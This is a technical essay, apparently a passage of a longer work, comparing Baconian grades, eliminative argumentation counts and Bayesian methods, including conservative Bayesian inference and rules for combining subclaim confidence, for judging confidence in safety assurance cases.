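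By the second rule, a claim and its negation can't both have positive grades, but both can have a grade of zero when no evidence bears on the question. A grade of zero therefore means that a claim is unproven, while an ordinary probability of zero means that it is false. Grigorova and Maibaum, in *On the Necessity of Evaluating Safety Evidence Weight*, accordingly treat Baconian grades as a measure of how complete the evidence is, and suggest reporting this measure as one of several confidence values. John Maynard Keynes called it the weight of evidence, meaning how much one knows compared with how much one doesn't, whichever side the evidence favours.

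Cohen used the rules to address a puzzle about lotteries. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing. If people accept every claim that is at least 99% probable, they will accept that each ticket will lose. They then seem committed to accepting that no ticket will win, which is false. On Cohen's account, the claim that a given ticket will lose and the claim that it will win both have grade zero. Nothing distinguishes one ticket from another, so people should suspend judgement about each.

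### Schum's witness

Most arguments have more than one step. David Schum, who studied evidence in legal settings, extended Cohen's grades to chains of inference. His main example is a witness who testifies that an event happened. To conclude that it did happen, a juror needs three steps, and each relies on a generalisation that may not hold for this witness:

- **Veracity:** people report what they believe, so the witness believes that the event happened.
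- **Objectivity:** people believe their senses, so the witness's senses gave evidence of the event.
- **Observational sensitivity:** people's senses record events correctly, so the event happened.

For each step the juror has a list of questions, such as whether the witness has a reason to lie. Suppose the answers favour the witness on $i$ of $n_v$ questions about veracity, $j$ of $n_o$ about objectivity and $k$ of $n_s$ about observational sensitivity. The juror accepts the conclusion of the first step at grade $i|n_v$, uses it as the premise of the second, and continues in the same way. The number of questions without a favourable answer grows along the chain, and by the end it is

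$$(n_v - i) + (n_o - j) + (n_s - k).$$

In 1991 Schum also gave a formula for the whole chain. The grade of the claim that the event happened is at least

$$\frac{i+j+k+3}{n_v+n_o+n_s+3}.$$

The formula adds 3 to both the numerator and the denominator to give the witness the benefit of the doubt once at each step. With favourable answers to four of six questions about veracity, three of four about objectivity and two of five about observational sensitivity, it gives 12/18. The difference between 18 and 12 is the number of questions still open, which is six.

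Schum insisted in the same work that Baconian grades, despite their resemblance to ordinary arithmetic, "cannot be meaningfully combined in any algebraic way". They are ordinal, like places in a race, which show who finished ahead but not by how many seconds. The step from 1|4 to 2|4 may add far more support than the step from 3|4 to 4|4, because the first variables on the list are the most likely to expose a false claim.

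Graydon suggests a way to reconcile the formula with the warning. He thinks Schum counted the open questions to explain why a higher grade is worth having, since fewer questions remain. Schum never meant the counts to be the grade, on this reading. The interpretation is charitable, but the alternative is that Schum ignored objections he had just listed.

### From a grade to a count

Eliminative argumentation kept Cohen's notation but replaced the tests with defeaters. In $i|n$, $n$ is the number of defeaters at or nearest the ends of the argument's branches, and $i$ is the number of these that the engineers have eliminated. In the example about ambiguous keypad markings, the argument contains eight defeaters. Two are general, and more specific ones replace them, which leaves six to count. The engineers have eliminated four, so the claim scores 4|6. The remaining two are that the people whose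 errors appear in the log were atypical users, and that they used the keypad under atypical conditions.

Goodenough and colleagues stress that $i|n$ is not a fraction. A score of 2|4 can't be reduced to 1|2, because it leaves two doubts open and 1|2 leaves only one.

To score a claim that rests on subclaims, engineers pool all the defeaters and count any shared ones once. Suppose two subclaims score 3|5 and 2|4, and the step from them to the claim they support has one defeater, which the engineers have eliminated. If the subclaims share no defeaters, the claim they support scores 6|10. If all the defeaters of the second subclaim also apply to the first, the score can be as low as 4|6.

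Unlike Cohen's rule for conjunctions, pooling can let careful work on one subclaim hide the neglect of another, which matters for safety. If one subclaim scores 9|10 and the other 0|2, the pooled score is 9|12. Under Cohen's rule, the two together would have grade zero because the second has no support.

### One test, two scores

The score also depends on how someone lists the doubts. Goodenough and colleagues show this with a small program of four blocks, each a sequence of instructions with one entry and one exit. The program runs block 1, then either block 2 or block 3, then block 4. They want to show that it contains no "egregious" error, meaning an error that causes a failure every time the program reaches it. Their single test runs blocks 1, 2 and 4 without a failure.

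One analyst lists a doubt for each of the program's four blocks. The test has cleared three, so the score is 3|4. Another analyst lists a doubt for each of the two paths through the program, 1→2→4 and 1→3→4. The test has cleared one, so the score is 1|2. Both analysts are competent and honest, and they have the same program, claim and evidence. The remaining doubt is also the same, since block 3 is the only part of the second path that the test didn't reach.

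The authors conclude that scores from differently structured arguments cannot be compared directly. Later attempts to calculate with the scores run into the same difficulty. In 2016 Duan and colleagues proposed converting the count into a beta distribution, a bell-like curve over the values from 0 to 1. As Graydon describes it, they set the parameter $\alpha$ to the number of doubts eliminated and $\beta$ to the number remaining, and measure uncertainty by the distance between the curve's two inflection points,

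$$\frac{2}{\alpha+\beta-2}\sqrt{\frac{(\alpha-1)(\beta-1)}{\alpha+\beta-3}} .$$

A score of 9|12 gives an uncertainty of about 0.27. If the analyst splits every doubt into two narrower ones, the score becomes 18|24 and the uncertainty falls to about 0.18, although nobody has learned anything new about the system.

A second problem arises even when everyone agrees on the list. Weinstock, Goodenough and Klein pointed out in 2013 that if one of two defeaters is more important than the other, eliminating either gives 1|2. Graydon supplies an extreme example. The claim is that some software meets a safety requirement, the evidence is a test report, and the two defeaters are:

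- the engineers tested the wrong version of the software;
- random memory errors corrupted the report while somebody was typing it in a word processor.

An engineer scores 1|2 for eliminating either one of the two doubts, even though ruling out the wrong version removes a serious doubt and ruling out memory errors achieves almost nothing.

In the formula $d(a-b)$ from the previous section, the gain from refuting a doubt depends on how plausible and how damaging the doubt was, but the Baconian count goes up by one for every doubt refuted.

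### Graydon's objection

Graydon traces the problem to three conditions in Cohen's definition that the count omits. Cohen required researchers to design the tests for a particular class of hypotheses, order those tests by relevance, and make each test include all the earlier ones. The first condition ensures that people compare only claims that have faced the same tests. The other two ensure that a higher grade always means more support.

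Ordering the doubts gives sensible grades in the test report example. If the wrong version is first on the list and memory errors second, the engineer who has ruled out only the wrong version has grade 1|2, while the engineer who has ruled out only memory errors has grade 0|2 because the first doubt remains.

The order needn't be perfect. Graydon notes that a poor order mainly wastes effort, because researchers will run more tests before they find the one that a false claim fails. Engineers also don't have to investigate the doubts in the agreed order. But without any agreed order, a case that eliminates more doubts may have weaker support than one that eliminates fewer.

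Cohen himself considered counting the trials a hypothesis passes, but rejected the idea in 1970. One of his reasons was that variables differ too much in importance. Whether a bird is in its mating season probably matters more to its plumage than the temperature does. Another was that nobody has grounds for equating a test in one field with a test in another. He held that only the two ends of the scale mean the same in every field: zero for a claim that has shown no resistance to falsification, and $n|n$ for one that has resisted every test on its list.

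A regulator therefore can't sensibly demand "at least 8|10" from every applicant's assurance case. Graydon accepted that a count might still be useful if most defeaters were similarly important, but in 2016 he knew of no study that had checked. He wanted proponents to show that the count's benefit outweighs the harm from cases where a larger number stands for less confidence. He also asked them to rename the count.

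### The proponents' replies

Weinstock and his co-authors addressed the problem of unequal doubts before Graydon wrote. Developers don't pad a safety case with extremely unlikely, harmless hazards to claim credit for dealing with them, and the three authors expected the same restraint with defeaters. They argued that if everyone leaves out the low-impact doubts, the rest can be counted without weighting them.

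This deals with the word processor but not with the general problem. Doubts that are all worth listing can still differ greatly in importance. Developers also have to judge how important a doubt is before they can leave it out, so it seems wasteful to record only "in" or "out". The restraint isn't guaranteed either. Practitioners interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* said that authors can often reword an ordinary claim as a defeater, and that this might artificially raise the apparent confidence in a case.

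The proponents' other main reply is that readers should look at the doubts that remain. Goodenough and colleagues write that the denominator is "not so interesting", because the doubts still open are why confidence falls short. In the four-block example, 3|4 and 1|2 both leave one doubt, so the disagreement seems to disappear.

The difference vanishes only because the test left a single block unchecked. Before the test, the first analyst had four open doubts and the second had two, about the same program. The number of remaining doubts therefore depends on the wording of the list as much as the score does. The reply is a poor argument for counting open doubts but a good one for publishing the list, because an entry such as "Nobody has run block 3" shows an engineer what to do next and lets a reader judge how much it matters.

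The proponents also maintain that a score of 2|3 represents more support than 1|3 and less than 3|3. This is right when a single case moves from one score to the next, since each step removes a doubt and adds none. The ranking can be wrong between two cases, even if they share the same list of doubts, because one may have eliminated two minor doubts and the other a single serious one.

Goodenough and colleagues acknowledged this weakness in 2012, writing that the number should take account of how likely or important each defeater is, and promised further work. By 2023 Goodenough and Weinstock, writing with Diemert and colleagues, were using verbal grades, such as "moderate" and "high", instead of a count. Diemert (2026), in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, which develops the Certus language, also has assessors state their belief in words, such as "very high". Such scales are ordinal,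 as Cohen's grades were, and they let an assessor treat a serious doubt differently from a trivial one. However, two assessors may not mean the same thing by "high".

### Ranking cases without counting

Graydon finds one kind of comparison in Schum's work that respects the ordinal nature of the grades. Take two witnesses and ask the same questions about both, in the same order. Let $i_1, j_1, k_1$ be the first witness's grades on the three lists and $i_2, j_2, k_2$ the second's. Then

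$$i_1 \ge i_2,\quad j_1 \ge j_2 \quad\text{and}\quad k_1 \ge k_2$$

together imply that the first witness's testimony has at least as much support as the second's. If each witness does better on a different list, the grades don't settle which has more support. Economists call this kind of comparison ranking by dominance.

The method carries over to assurance cases that share a structure. Suppose a regulator is comparing three protection systems. Each has an argument that runs from a test log to reliable operation in the plant, and the regulator has put the doubts about each step in order of importance:

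- **From the log to the test results:** the oracle missed failures; engineers left failed runs out of the log; the log contains clerical errors.
- **From the test results to real demands:** the tests left out common demands; they left out rare emergencies; their timing was unrealistic; they ignored extreme temperatures.
- **From the tested system to the installed one:** the software version differs; the hardware differs.

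A system's grade on a list is the number of doubts that come before the first one its engineers have not eliminated. The engineers of system C have eliminated every doubt except the first, about the oracle. Those of A and B have eliminated only the doubts counted in their grades.

| System | Log to results (of 3) | Results to demands (of 4) | Tested to installed (of 2) | Simple count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
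| A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6\|9 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5\|9 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 2 | 8\|9 |

A outranks B because it does better on the first list and equally well on the others. A and C can't be ranked against each other. C has more thorough tests, but nobody has checked whether its oracle detects failures, and if it doesn't, a log without failures is worthless. How far the better tests make up for this depends on how likely the oracle is to be wrong, which the grades don't measure. The simple count puts C well ahead of both A and B because it doesn't reflect this problem.

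The result still depends on the order of the lists. Suppose a second regulator thinks engineers are most likely to leave out failed runs, puts clerical errors next and moves the oracle to third place. On the first list, C now has grade 2 and B has grade 1, while A still has 3. C therefore outranks B, whereas the first regulator couldn't rank the two. Schum expected such disagreements in court, where lawyers would argue about which questions matter most. Engineers may have the same difficulty, as Graydon doubts that they always have evidence about which of two defeaters is more serious.

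Ranking by dominance also becomes less useful as arguments grow. If two cases were equally likely to be ahead on each list, independently and without ties, the chance that one would be ahead on all $m$ lists is $2^{1-m}$. That is one in four for three lists and about one in 500 for ten. In practice, one case would probably dominate the other somewhat more often, because a careful team tends to be careful throughout. But two cases for different kinds of system will rarely have the same steps and doubts to compare.

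The comparison works best between two versions of one case, such as before and after a year of further testing, because both versions then have the same list of doubts. If the engineers have only eliminated doubts and found no new ones, the later version ranks at least as high, whatever order anybody prefers. If they have found a new doubt, they have to add it to both versions before comparing them. This may lower the earlier version's grade, which is reasonable because the doubt applied to that version too, although nobody had yet thought of it.

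## Weighing one piece of evidence with Bayes' theorem

Cohen's grades can rank some claims, but a regulator can't use them to find out how probable a claim is. Assessors can calculate that probability with Bayes' theorem if they are willing to state how probable they thought the claim was before seeing the evidence, and how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. They first have to decide which claim the evidence bears on.

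### Measured claims and useful claims

In Assurance 2.0, bringing a test report into an argument takes two steps. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of engineers who test software against its requirements and record how much of the code the tests ran.

1. The report supports a measured claim, which describes the evidence. Here it is that the tests achieved the specified coverage of the code.
2. The measured claim supports a useful claim, which matters to the argument. Here it is that the software contains no unreachable code. Such code, for example a debugging routine that developers have switched off, is a hazard because a fault might let it run.

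Bloomfield and Rushby normally give the first step a probability of 1, since the measured claim should only state what the evidence is. The doubt then belongs to the second step. This step relies on a theory of why such tests would expose unreachable code, and on a side-claim, for instance that the engineers measured coverage on the executable program and not on the source code. (A compiler can add instructions that the source doesn't contain.) Confidence in the useful claim is

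$$P(\text{useful claim} \mid \text{measured claim}) \times \text{confidence in the side-claim},$$

so 95% and 98% give about 93%.

People who go straight from data to a useful claim can get it badly wrong. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) illustrates this with a story from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes, but had data only on the planes that returned. These had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. The careful measured claim is that a plane can survive more damage to its fuselage than to its engines. The statistician Abraham Wald concluded that planes with heavy engine damage had not come back, and advised putting the armour where there were no holes.

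McCardel, Holloway and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Coherent View of Evidence in Safety Assurance*, argue that something is evidence only of a particular claim, and only given certain background beliefs. A rock on the floor beyond a broken window suggests that a rock broke the window, unless the rock was already there. To find such conditions, they suggest imagining a well-informed opponent who accepts the evidence but rejects the claim, and asking what else this person must believe.

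In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby want enough side-claims to make each reasoning step deductive. McCardel and colleagues think this is generally a mistake for evidence, because the premise that would make the step deductive will almost always be too strong. One alternative is to leave the second step non-deductive and give it a probability.

### Prior, posterior and likelihood ratio

Write $C$ for the useful claim, $\lnot C$ for its negation and $E$ for the evidence. The prior, $P(C)$, is the assessor's confidence in the claim before seeing the evidence, and the posterior, $P(C \mid E)$, is the confidence afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' theorem connects the three:

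$$\frac{P(C \mid E)}{P(\lnot C \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \lnot C)} \times \frac{P(C)}{P(\lnot C)} .$$

In words, the odds after the evidence are the likelihood ratio times the odds before it. I. J. Good, who worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing during the war, measured the weight of evidence by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio,

$$\log \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \lnot C)} .$$

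Good's weight of evidence is zero for irrelevant evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. As the encyclopedia entry *Inductive Logic* explains, the likelihood ratios of independent results multiply, so their weights can be summed.

An observation that fits a claim can still count against it. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) retells Good's example about the claim that all ravens are black. Suppose we live in one of two worlds, each with a million other birds. One has 100 black ravens and no white ones, and the other has 1,000 black ravens and one white one. We pick a bird at random, and it is a black raven. Picking a black raven is about ten times as likely in the world with the white raven, so the observation is evidence that not all ravens are black.

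### A high posterior from a poor test

Suppose two teams each report that their tests achieved the specified coverage. One team has written new code with care but measured coverage only on the source. The other has inherited old code full of leftovers and measured coverage on the executable program. With invented but plausible numbers:

| | New code, source coverage | Old code, executable coverage |
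|---|---|---|
| Prior confidence in no unreachable code | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Chance of this report if the claim is true | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Chance of this report if the claim is false | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.1 | 33 |
| Good's measure (base 10) | 0.04 | 1.52 |
| Posterior confidence | 0.954 | 0.892 |

The new code has the higher posterior because the assessors were already 95% confident in the claim. Its test report adds almost nothing, since they would have expected much the same report from code with unreachable parts. The old code's report had a much larger effect, moving the claim from probably false to probably true.

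Strong evidence can also leave a low posterior. Suppose a medical test detects every case of a disease that 1% of people have, and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 10, but the chance that the patient is ill is only about 9%. People asked for this probability answer 85% on average. Psychologists usually call this a fallacy, but Bloomfield and Rushby prefer the explanation that people are reporting how strongly the result supports the diagnosis rather than how probable the diagnosis is.

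Philosophers call quantities such as Good's "confirmation measures". Assessors need the posterior to decide whether to believe a claim, and a confirmation measure to decide whether a piece of evidence is a reason to believe it. Bloomfield and Rushby first use a confirmation measure to check that the evidence discriminates, and only then propagate the posterior up the argument. Someone who looked only at the posterior for the new code might conclude that source coverage is a good test and rely on it in the next project, where the prior may be much lower.

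The many confirmation measures don't always rank evidence in the same order. Bloomfield and Rushby expect them to agree when evidence is strong, but this can fail when the prior is high. Keynes's measure is $\log\,[P(C \mid E)/P(C)]$. For evidence that raises confidence from 90% to 99.9%, the likelihood ratio is 111, yet Keynes's measure is only 0.05 because a probability of 0.9 has little room to rise. For evidence that raises confidence from 10% to 30%, the likelihood ratio is below 4, but Keynes's measure is 0.48. Safety claims tend to start with high priors, so Good's measure, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, suits them better. Using it also requires assessors to estimate how probable the evidence would be if the claim were false, which people who believe in their system may not think to consider.

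### Predicting from failure-free trials

When the evidence is a long run of tests without a failure, it is hard to state the probability of that evidence if the claim is false. A system with critical faults might fail on every second demand or on one in a million, and its chance of passing $n$ trials depends on that failure rate.

One answer is the flat prior behind the earlier figure of 4,602 tests, with every failure rate $q$ from 0 to 1 equally likely. After $n$ trials without a failure, the probability of surviving another $t$ is

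$$\frac{\int_0^1 (1-q)^{n+t}\,dq}{\int_0^1 (1-q)^{n}\,dq} = \frac{n+1}{n+t+1} .$$

This is about 50% for $t = n$ and 9% for $t = 10n$. Regulators want catastrophic failures of an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that an engineer who knew nothing else about the system would have to test it for roughly a billion hours, or 115,000 years, and even then the chance of another billion hours without a failure would be about 50%.

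Engineers also know that they designed and checked the software with great care. In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) suppose that an assessor will state only one number, the confidence $p$ that the software has no critical faults. The remaining probability, $1-p$, is that the software is faulty and has an unknown failure rate. They then find the beliefs about this rate that give the most pessimistic prediction. Researchers call this approach conservative Bayesian inference. The derivation has three steps.

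**The worst case has a single failure rate.** Let $M$ be the probability that faulty software passes the $n$ trials, averaged over the failure rates $q$ it might have. Its probability of surviving all $n+t$ demands is the average of $\left[(1-q)^n\right]^{1+t/n}$. The function $x^{1+t/n}$ curves upwards, so this average is at least $M^{1+t/n}$, with equality if there is only one possible rate. Replacing a spread of rates with the single rate that gives the same $M$ therefore cannot raise the probability of surviving all $n+t$ demands.

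**Write down the prediction for one rate.** With confidence $p$ in no faults and $1-p$ in a failure rate of $q$, the probability of surviving the next $t$ demands is

$$R(q) = \frac{p + (1-p)(1-q)^{n+t}}{p + (1-p)(1-q)^{n}} .$$

$R$ is 1 when $q$ is 0, because the software never fails, and also when $q$ is 1, because a single successful trial proves that the software isn't faulty. $R$ is therefore lowest at some $q$ between 0 and 1.

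**Minimise over the rate.** Let $s = (1-q)^n$ and $k = t/n$. Setting the derivative of $R$ with respect to $s$ to zero gives

$$(1+k)\,p\,s^{k} + k(1-p)\,s^{k+1} = p, \qquad R_{\min} = (1+k)\,s^{k} .$$

For $p = 0.9$ and $t = 10n$, the first equation becomes $9.9\,s^{10} + s^{11} = 0.9$. The solution is $s \approx 0.781$, so the guaranteed survival probability is $11 \times 0.781^{10}$, or about 92.7%. In this worst case, faulty software fails about once in $4n$ demands. It has a 78% chance of passing the trials but an 8% chance of surviving the following $10n$ demands.

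The guarantee depends only on $p$ and on the ratio of future demands to past trials:

| | $t = n$ | $t = 10n$ | $t = 100n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat prior (large $n$) | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| Conservative, $p = 0.5$ | 83% | 60% | 52% |
| Conservative, $p = 0.9$ | 97% | 93% | 91% |
| Conservative, $p = 0.99$ | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.1% |

The guarantee never drops below $p$, however far ahead one looks. It is highest over short periods, which helps when a new aircraft enters service. In the first months only a few planes fly, and their flights then count as trials for predicting the next period. Bloomfield and Rushby think 10,000 hours of testing might be enough to begin with.

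In this table, a flat prior predicts far worse survival than the conservative method, but it isn't always more cautious. Suppose the assessor keeps $p = 0.9$ and spreads the other 10% evenly over all failure rates. After 1,000 trials, the predicted chance of surviving another 10,000 demands is 99.99%, while the conservative method guarantees only 92.7%. Strigini and Povyakalo call the caution of such a prior deceptive. The prior implies that faulty software fails on half of all demands on average. Software that bad would almost certainly have failed in the first few trials, so passing all 1,000 seems to prove that there are no faults. The prior gives too little weight to the more dangerous possibility of a fault just rare enough to escape the tests.

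Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, measured how much a flat prior can overstate confidence in a system even without a separate $p$. They chose three reliability targets that each take 4,602 failure-free trials to reach with a flat prior. They then kept only the probabilities that this prior assigns to very low, low and higher failure rates, and used the worst-case prior consistent with them. The required number of trials rose to between 39,000 and 52,000.

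The guarantee applies only to the question that the assessor asked. The probability that the software has no faults is 92% in the worst case above, but it would stay at 90% if the only possible faults were so rare that $n$ trials could hardly reveal them. The guarantee also holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real demands, which excludes systems that behave differently under test.

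One failure removes the guarantee altogether, because the software then certainly has a fault. An assessor who has said nothing about how often faulty software fails must allow that it might nearly always fail. Strigini and Povyakalo defend this result on the grounds that engineers who see a critical failure in a supposedly perfect product normally withdraw it and look for the fault. Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor who wants any guarantee after a failure also needs prior evidence that the software is very reliable even if it isn't perfect.

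### What justifies the prior confidence

With $p = 0.9$, the assessor could have guaranteed 90% survival before running any trials. The $n$ trials add less than three percentage points for $t = 10n$, so most of the guarantee comes from $p$. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two ways to support the value of $p$.

An organisation can point to similar fault-free products that it made with the same process, but it needs a long record of them. If only 90% of its products were fault-free, it would still have about a 5% chance of making 29 good ones in a row, so it needs roughly 29 in a row to show, at the usual 95% level, that the true share is above 90%.

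It can also estimate how many faults its programs contain before verification and what share verification removes. If a program contains two faults on average and verification removes 95%, an average of 0.1 remain. If faults occur independently, the chance that none remains is $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90%.

Both arguments assume that people know which past products had no faults, but people can only know that nobody has found one. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore suggest replacing "no faults" with a failure rate very close to zero, a claim that long operation can support. They also admit that data on how well development methods work isn't widely available. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, 2014) proposes experiments to test whether following assurance standards justifies confidence that software is fault-free. Safety-critical software should fail too rarely for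 anyone to compare standards by counting failures in service.

A $p$ that seems high for one system can be low for an industry. Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, notes that if regulators certify ten aircraft types at $p = 0.9$, they should expect one of them to have faults. Strigini and Povyakalo add that passengers would hardly accept a 10% chance of faults if those faults might bring down one flight in 100. Trials are therefore worth more than the three percentage points they add to $p$, because they also make it unlikely that faulty software fails that often.

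### The same evidence graded both ways

Suppose the claim is that a reactor's protection software has no critical faults. Engineers have agreed on a series of four tests in Cohen's manner, all of which fault-free software would pass. The software has passed three, and nobody has run the fourth. An assessor starts at even odds and estimates how likely faulty software would be to pass each test after passing the ones before it.

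| Test | Chance that faulty software passes | Odds of no faults | Confidence | Baconian grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 to 1 | 50% | 0\|4 |
| Many kinds of demand | 0.2 | 5 to 1 | 83% | 1\|4 |
| Also with broken sensors | 0.5 | 10 to 1 | 91% | 2\|4 |
| Also at extreme temperatures | 0.8 | 12.5 to 1 | 93% | 3\|4 |
| Also with unstable power | not run | | | |

**Ignorance.** The starting grade of 0|4 shows that nobody has tested anything. The starting confidence of 50% could mean the same, or it could mean that half of a thousand similar programs had faults. A second, untested program whose makers have an excellent record might also have a confidence of 93%, but its grade would still be 0|4. Bayesians can reply that they don't have to claim more knowledge than they have. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states one number and assumes the worst case for the rest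 of the prior.

A confidence of 93% in the claim implies a 7% chance of critical faults, which a regulator can multiply by the cost of an accident. Cohen's rule gives the negation of the claim a grade of zero, so the regulator still has to decide about the reactor but has no probability to multiply.

**Repeated tests.** Another thousand runs of the third test would leave the grade at 3|4. In a Bayesian analysis, each repetition helps less than the last if the assessor models it sensibly. If all failure rates are equally likely for faulty software, the first successful trial doubles the odds of no faults, while the thousandth raises them by 0.1%. The odds still rise without limit, even if the software has a fault that appears only when the power is unstable and the test never reveals it. An assessor can prevent this by allowing for such a fault in the model. Bloomfield and Rushby show that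 a second piece of evidence helps most when, given the first, it would be surprising if the claim were false but not if it were true. More successes on the same test are seldom surprising, so they recommend a different kind of evidence, such as static analysis.

The first test raised confidence by 33 percentage points and the third by less than two, but each raised the grade by one. Cohen's order ranks the first test highest but doesn't measure how much more it matters. To get the more detailed Bayesian result, the assessor had to supply the chances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A colleague who put them at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 would get a confidence of 74%. The two would still agree on the grade if they accepted the same tests in the same order.

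Baconians can argue that the prior in a safety case is often the developers' good opinion of their own work. A high posterior may reflect little else, as with the new code and its source coverage. A Baconian grade, in contrast, rises only when the system passes a test it could have failed. Bayesians can answer that a regulator who approves the reactor at 3|4 has already judged that the fourth test probably wouldn't reveal a fault. If the regulator states this judgement as a probability, others can challenge it, and the regulator can compare the risk with the cost of running the test.

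The Bayesian argument is stronger for the decision itself, because a grade can't be weighed against the harm an accident would do. But nobody could tell from the 93% that the software has never run on unstable power, and reporting that next to the number takes almost no effort.

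## Combining confidence from subclaims to the top claim

At each step up to the top claim, an assessor needs a rule for calculating confidence in a claim from confidence in its subclaims. Bloomfield and Rushby compare several rules on a claim with three subclaims, in which the assessors have confidence of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. The resulting confidence in the claim ranges from 0.55 to 0.997, depending on the rule.

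The spread is so wide because subclaims can support a claim in different ways. The claim may need all of them to be true, each may support the claim separately, or each may cover one of the situations that the system could meet. The assessor has to decide which of these relations holds before calculating anything.

### When every subclaim has to be true

Take a deductive step with three subclaims, and imagine 100 equally likely scenarios. The first subclaim is false in 10 of them, the second in 15 and the third in 20. If no scenario makes two subclaims false at once, 45 scenarios contain a false subclaim and 55 do not. Any overlap leaves more than 55. Writing $d_i$ for the doubt about subclaim $i$, confidence is therefore at least

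$$\max\big(0,\;1-(d_1+d_2+d_3)\big) = 1-(0.10+0.15+0.20) = 0.55 .$$

This rule, the sum of doubts, is the Fréchet lower bound for a conjunction. It holds however the subclaims depend on one another, but it gives the exact probability that all of them are true only when at most one can be false.

At the opposite extreme, the failures overlap as much as possible. The 10 scenarios in which one subclaim is false and the 15 in which another is false are then all among the 20 in which the weakest is false, so 80 scenarios contain no false subclaim. Confidence that all the subclaims are true can never exceed confidence in the weakest one, which is 0.8 here.

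The product rule gives a result between these limits. The first subclaim is true in 90 scenarios. If this tells us nothing about the second, the second is true in 85% of the 90, and if neither tells us anything about the third, the third is true in 80% of what remains:

$$0.9 \times 0.85 \times 0.8 = 0.612 .$$

This is exact when the subclaims are independent. Without independence, the assessor can use the chain rule of probability,

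$$P(A \land B \land C) = P(A)\;P(B \mid A)\;P(C \mid A \land B),$$

which is always correct but needs conditional probabilities. Bloomfield and Rushby suppose that the second subclaim has probability 0.89 if the first is true, and the third 0.95 if both are. The result is 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95, or 0.761.

The chain rule suits subclaims about successive events. For an infusion pump, the subclaims might be that the detector registers an air bubble, that the controller closes a clamp once the detector has registered it, and that the clamp holds once closed. Each later subclaim is already worded as conditional on the one before, so the assessor can multiply the confidences without adjusting them, as Bloomfield and Rushby do for an AI incident-response procedure.

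### Why Bloomfield and Rushby changed their method

Assurance 2.0 used to offer only two calculations, the product rule and the sum of doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby meant them mainly for less critical systems, where developers trade assurance effort against confidence. In their December 2025 report, they stopped recommending either rule for general use. Under both rules, calculated confidence falls at every level of the argument, so confidence in the top claim always comes out very low. It also hardly depends on how the argument is built.

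Simple examples reproduce both complaints. With 100 pieces of evidence at 99% confidence each, multiplying the confidences gives 37%, and adding the doubts leaves zero confidence. Barrett and colleagues also point out that in arguments of typical size, small doubts about the evidence can add up to a large one. The product also doesn't reflect the argument's structure, since four pieces of evidence at 95% give 81% whether all four support one claim directly or two pairs support two intermediate claims.

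The product rule can correctly give a low result. If a system is safe only when 100 independent things are true, and each has a 1% chance of being false, confidence in its safety should be 37%, and the regulator ought to know that. But the rule is wrong when the claim doesn't need all its subclaims. Suppose testing alone gives 95% confidence that some software contains no unreachable code, and engineers add a static analysis that alone gives 90%. The product rule lowers confidence to 85.5%, even though the added analysis also supports the claim.

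Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that logic and probability should treat the step from subclaims to the top claim differently. The logical check still requires every subclaim to be true, while the confidence calculation depends on why the subclaims were included. They keep the product for chains, and they still find both old rules useful as warnings because a single weak subclaim sharply lowers the result.

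### Evidence that removes concerns

The new method uses a rectangle to represent the scenarios in which, as far as anybody can tell from background knowledge, the claim would be false. Bloomfield and Rushby call each scenario a concern, and area represents probability. Testing rules out some concerns and so covers part of the rectangle. The share it covers is the confidence that testing provides. Static analysis covers another part, which may overlap the first.

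Confidence from both together is the area that at least one of them covers. To find it, add the two areas and subtract the overlap, which the sum would otherwise count twice:

$$P(A \cup B) = P(A) + P(B) - P(A \cap B).$$

If the two methods are independent, static analysis rules out 90% of the concerns that testing missed, just as it rules out 90% of the rest. Testing missed 5%, so 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%, remain. Confidence is 99.5%. This rule is the product of doubts, and for the three subclaims in the first example it gives

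$$1 - 0.10 \times 0.15 \times 0.20 = 0.997 .$$

If static analysis rules out only concerns that testing has already ruled out, confidence stays at the 95% from testing. Whenever support overlaps fully, the combined confidence is the highest of the separate confidences, which is 0.9 in the three-subclaim example. This is the Fréchet lower bound for a union, so the combined confidence can't be lower, whatever the dependence. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend it as a cautious limit when nobody can justify independence, but see little other use for it.

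In this example, full overlap leaves ten times as much doubt as independence, 5% instead of 0.5%. Testing and static analysis work differently, but they may miss the same faults if both teams rely on the same mistaken specification. The possible range is wider when the support is weaker. For two lines of support at 49% each, multiplying the doubts gives 74% coverage, but the true coverage could be anywhere from 49% to 98%.

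The picture also starts with the whole rectangle uncovered, which means zero confidence before any evidence, whereas real assessors usually start with some confidence. An assessor might be 90% confident beforehand, with the test results alone raising this to 95% and the static analysis alone leaving it at 90%. By Bayes' theorem, the static analysis then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it adds no support and the two together still justify only 95%. The product of doubts gives 99.5% because it counts the assessor's prior confidence as support from the static analysis.

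If the assessor started at even odds, the same two figures correspond to likelihood ratios of 19 and 9. Together they give odds of 171 to 1, or 99.4%, which is close to the confidence given by the product of doubts. The rule is therefore reasonable when each percentage reflects only what that line of evidence contributes, but too optimistic when the percentages are posteriors that share a high prior.

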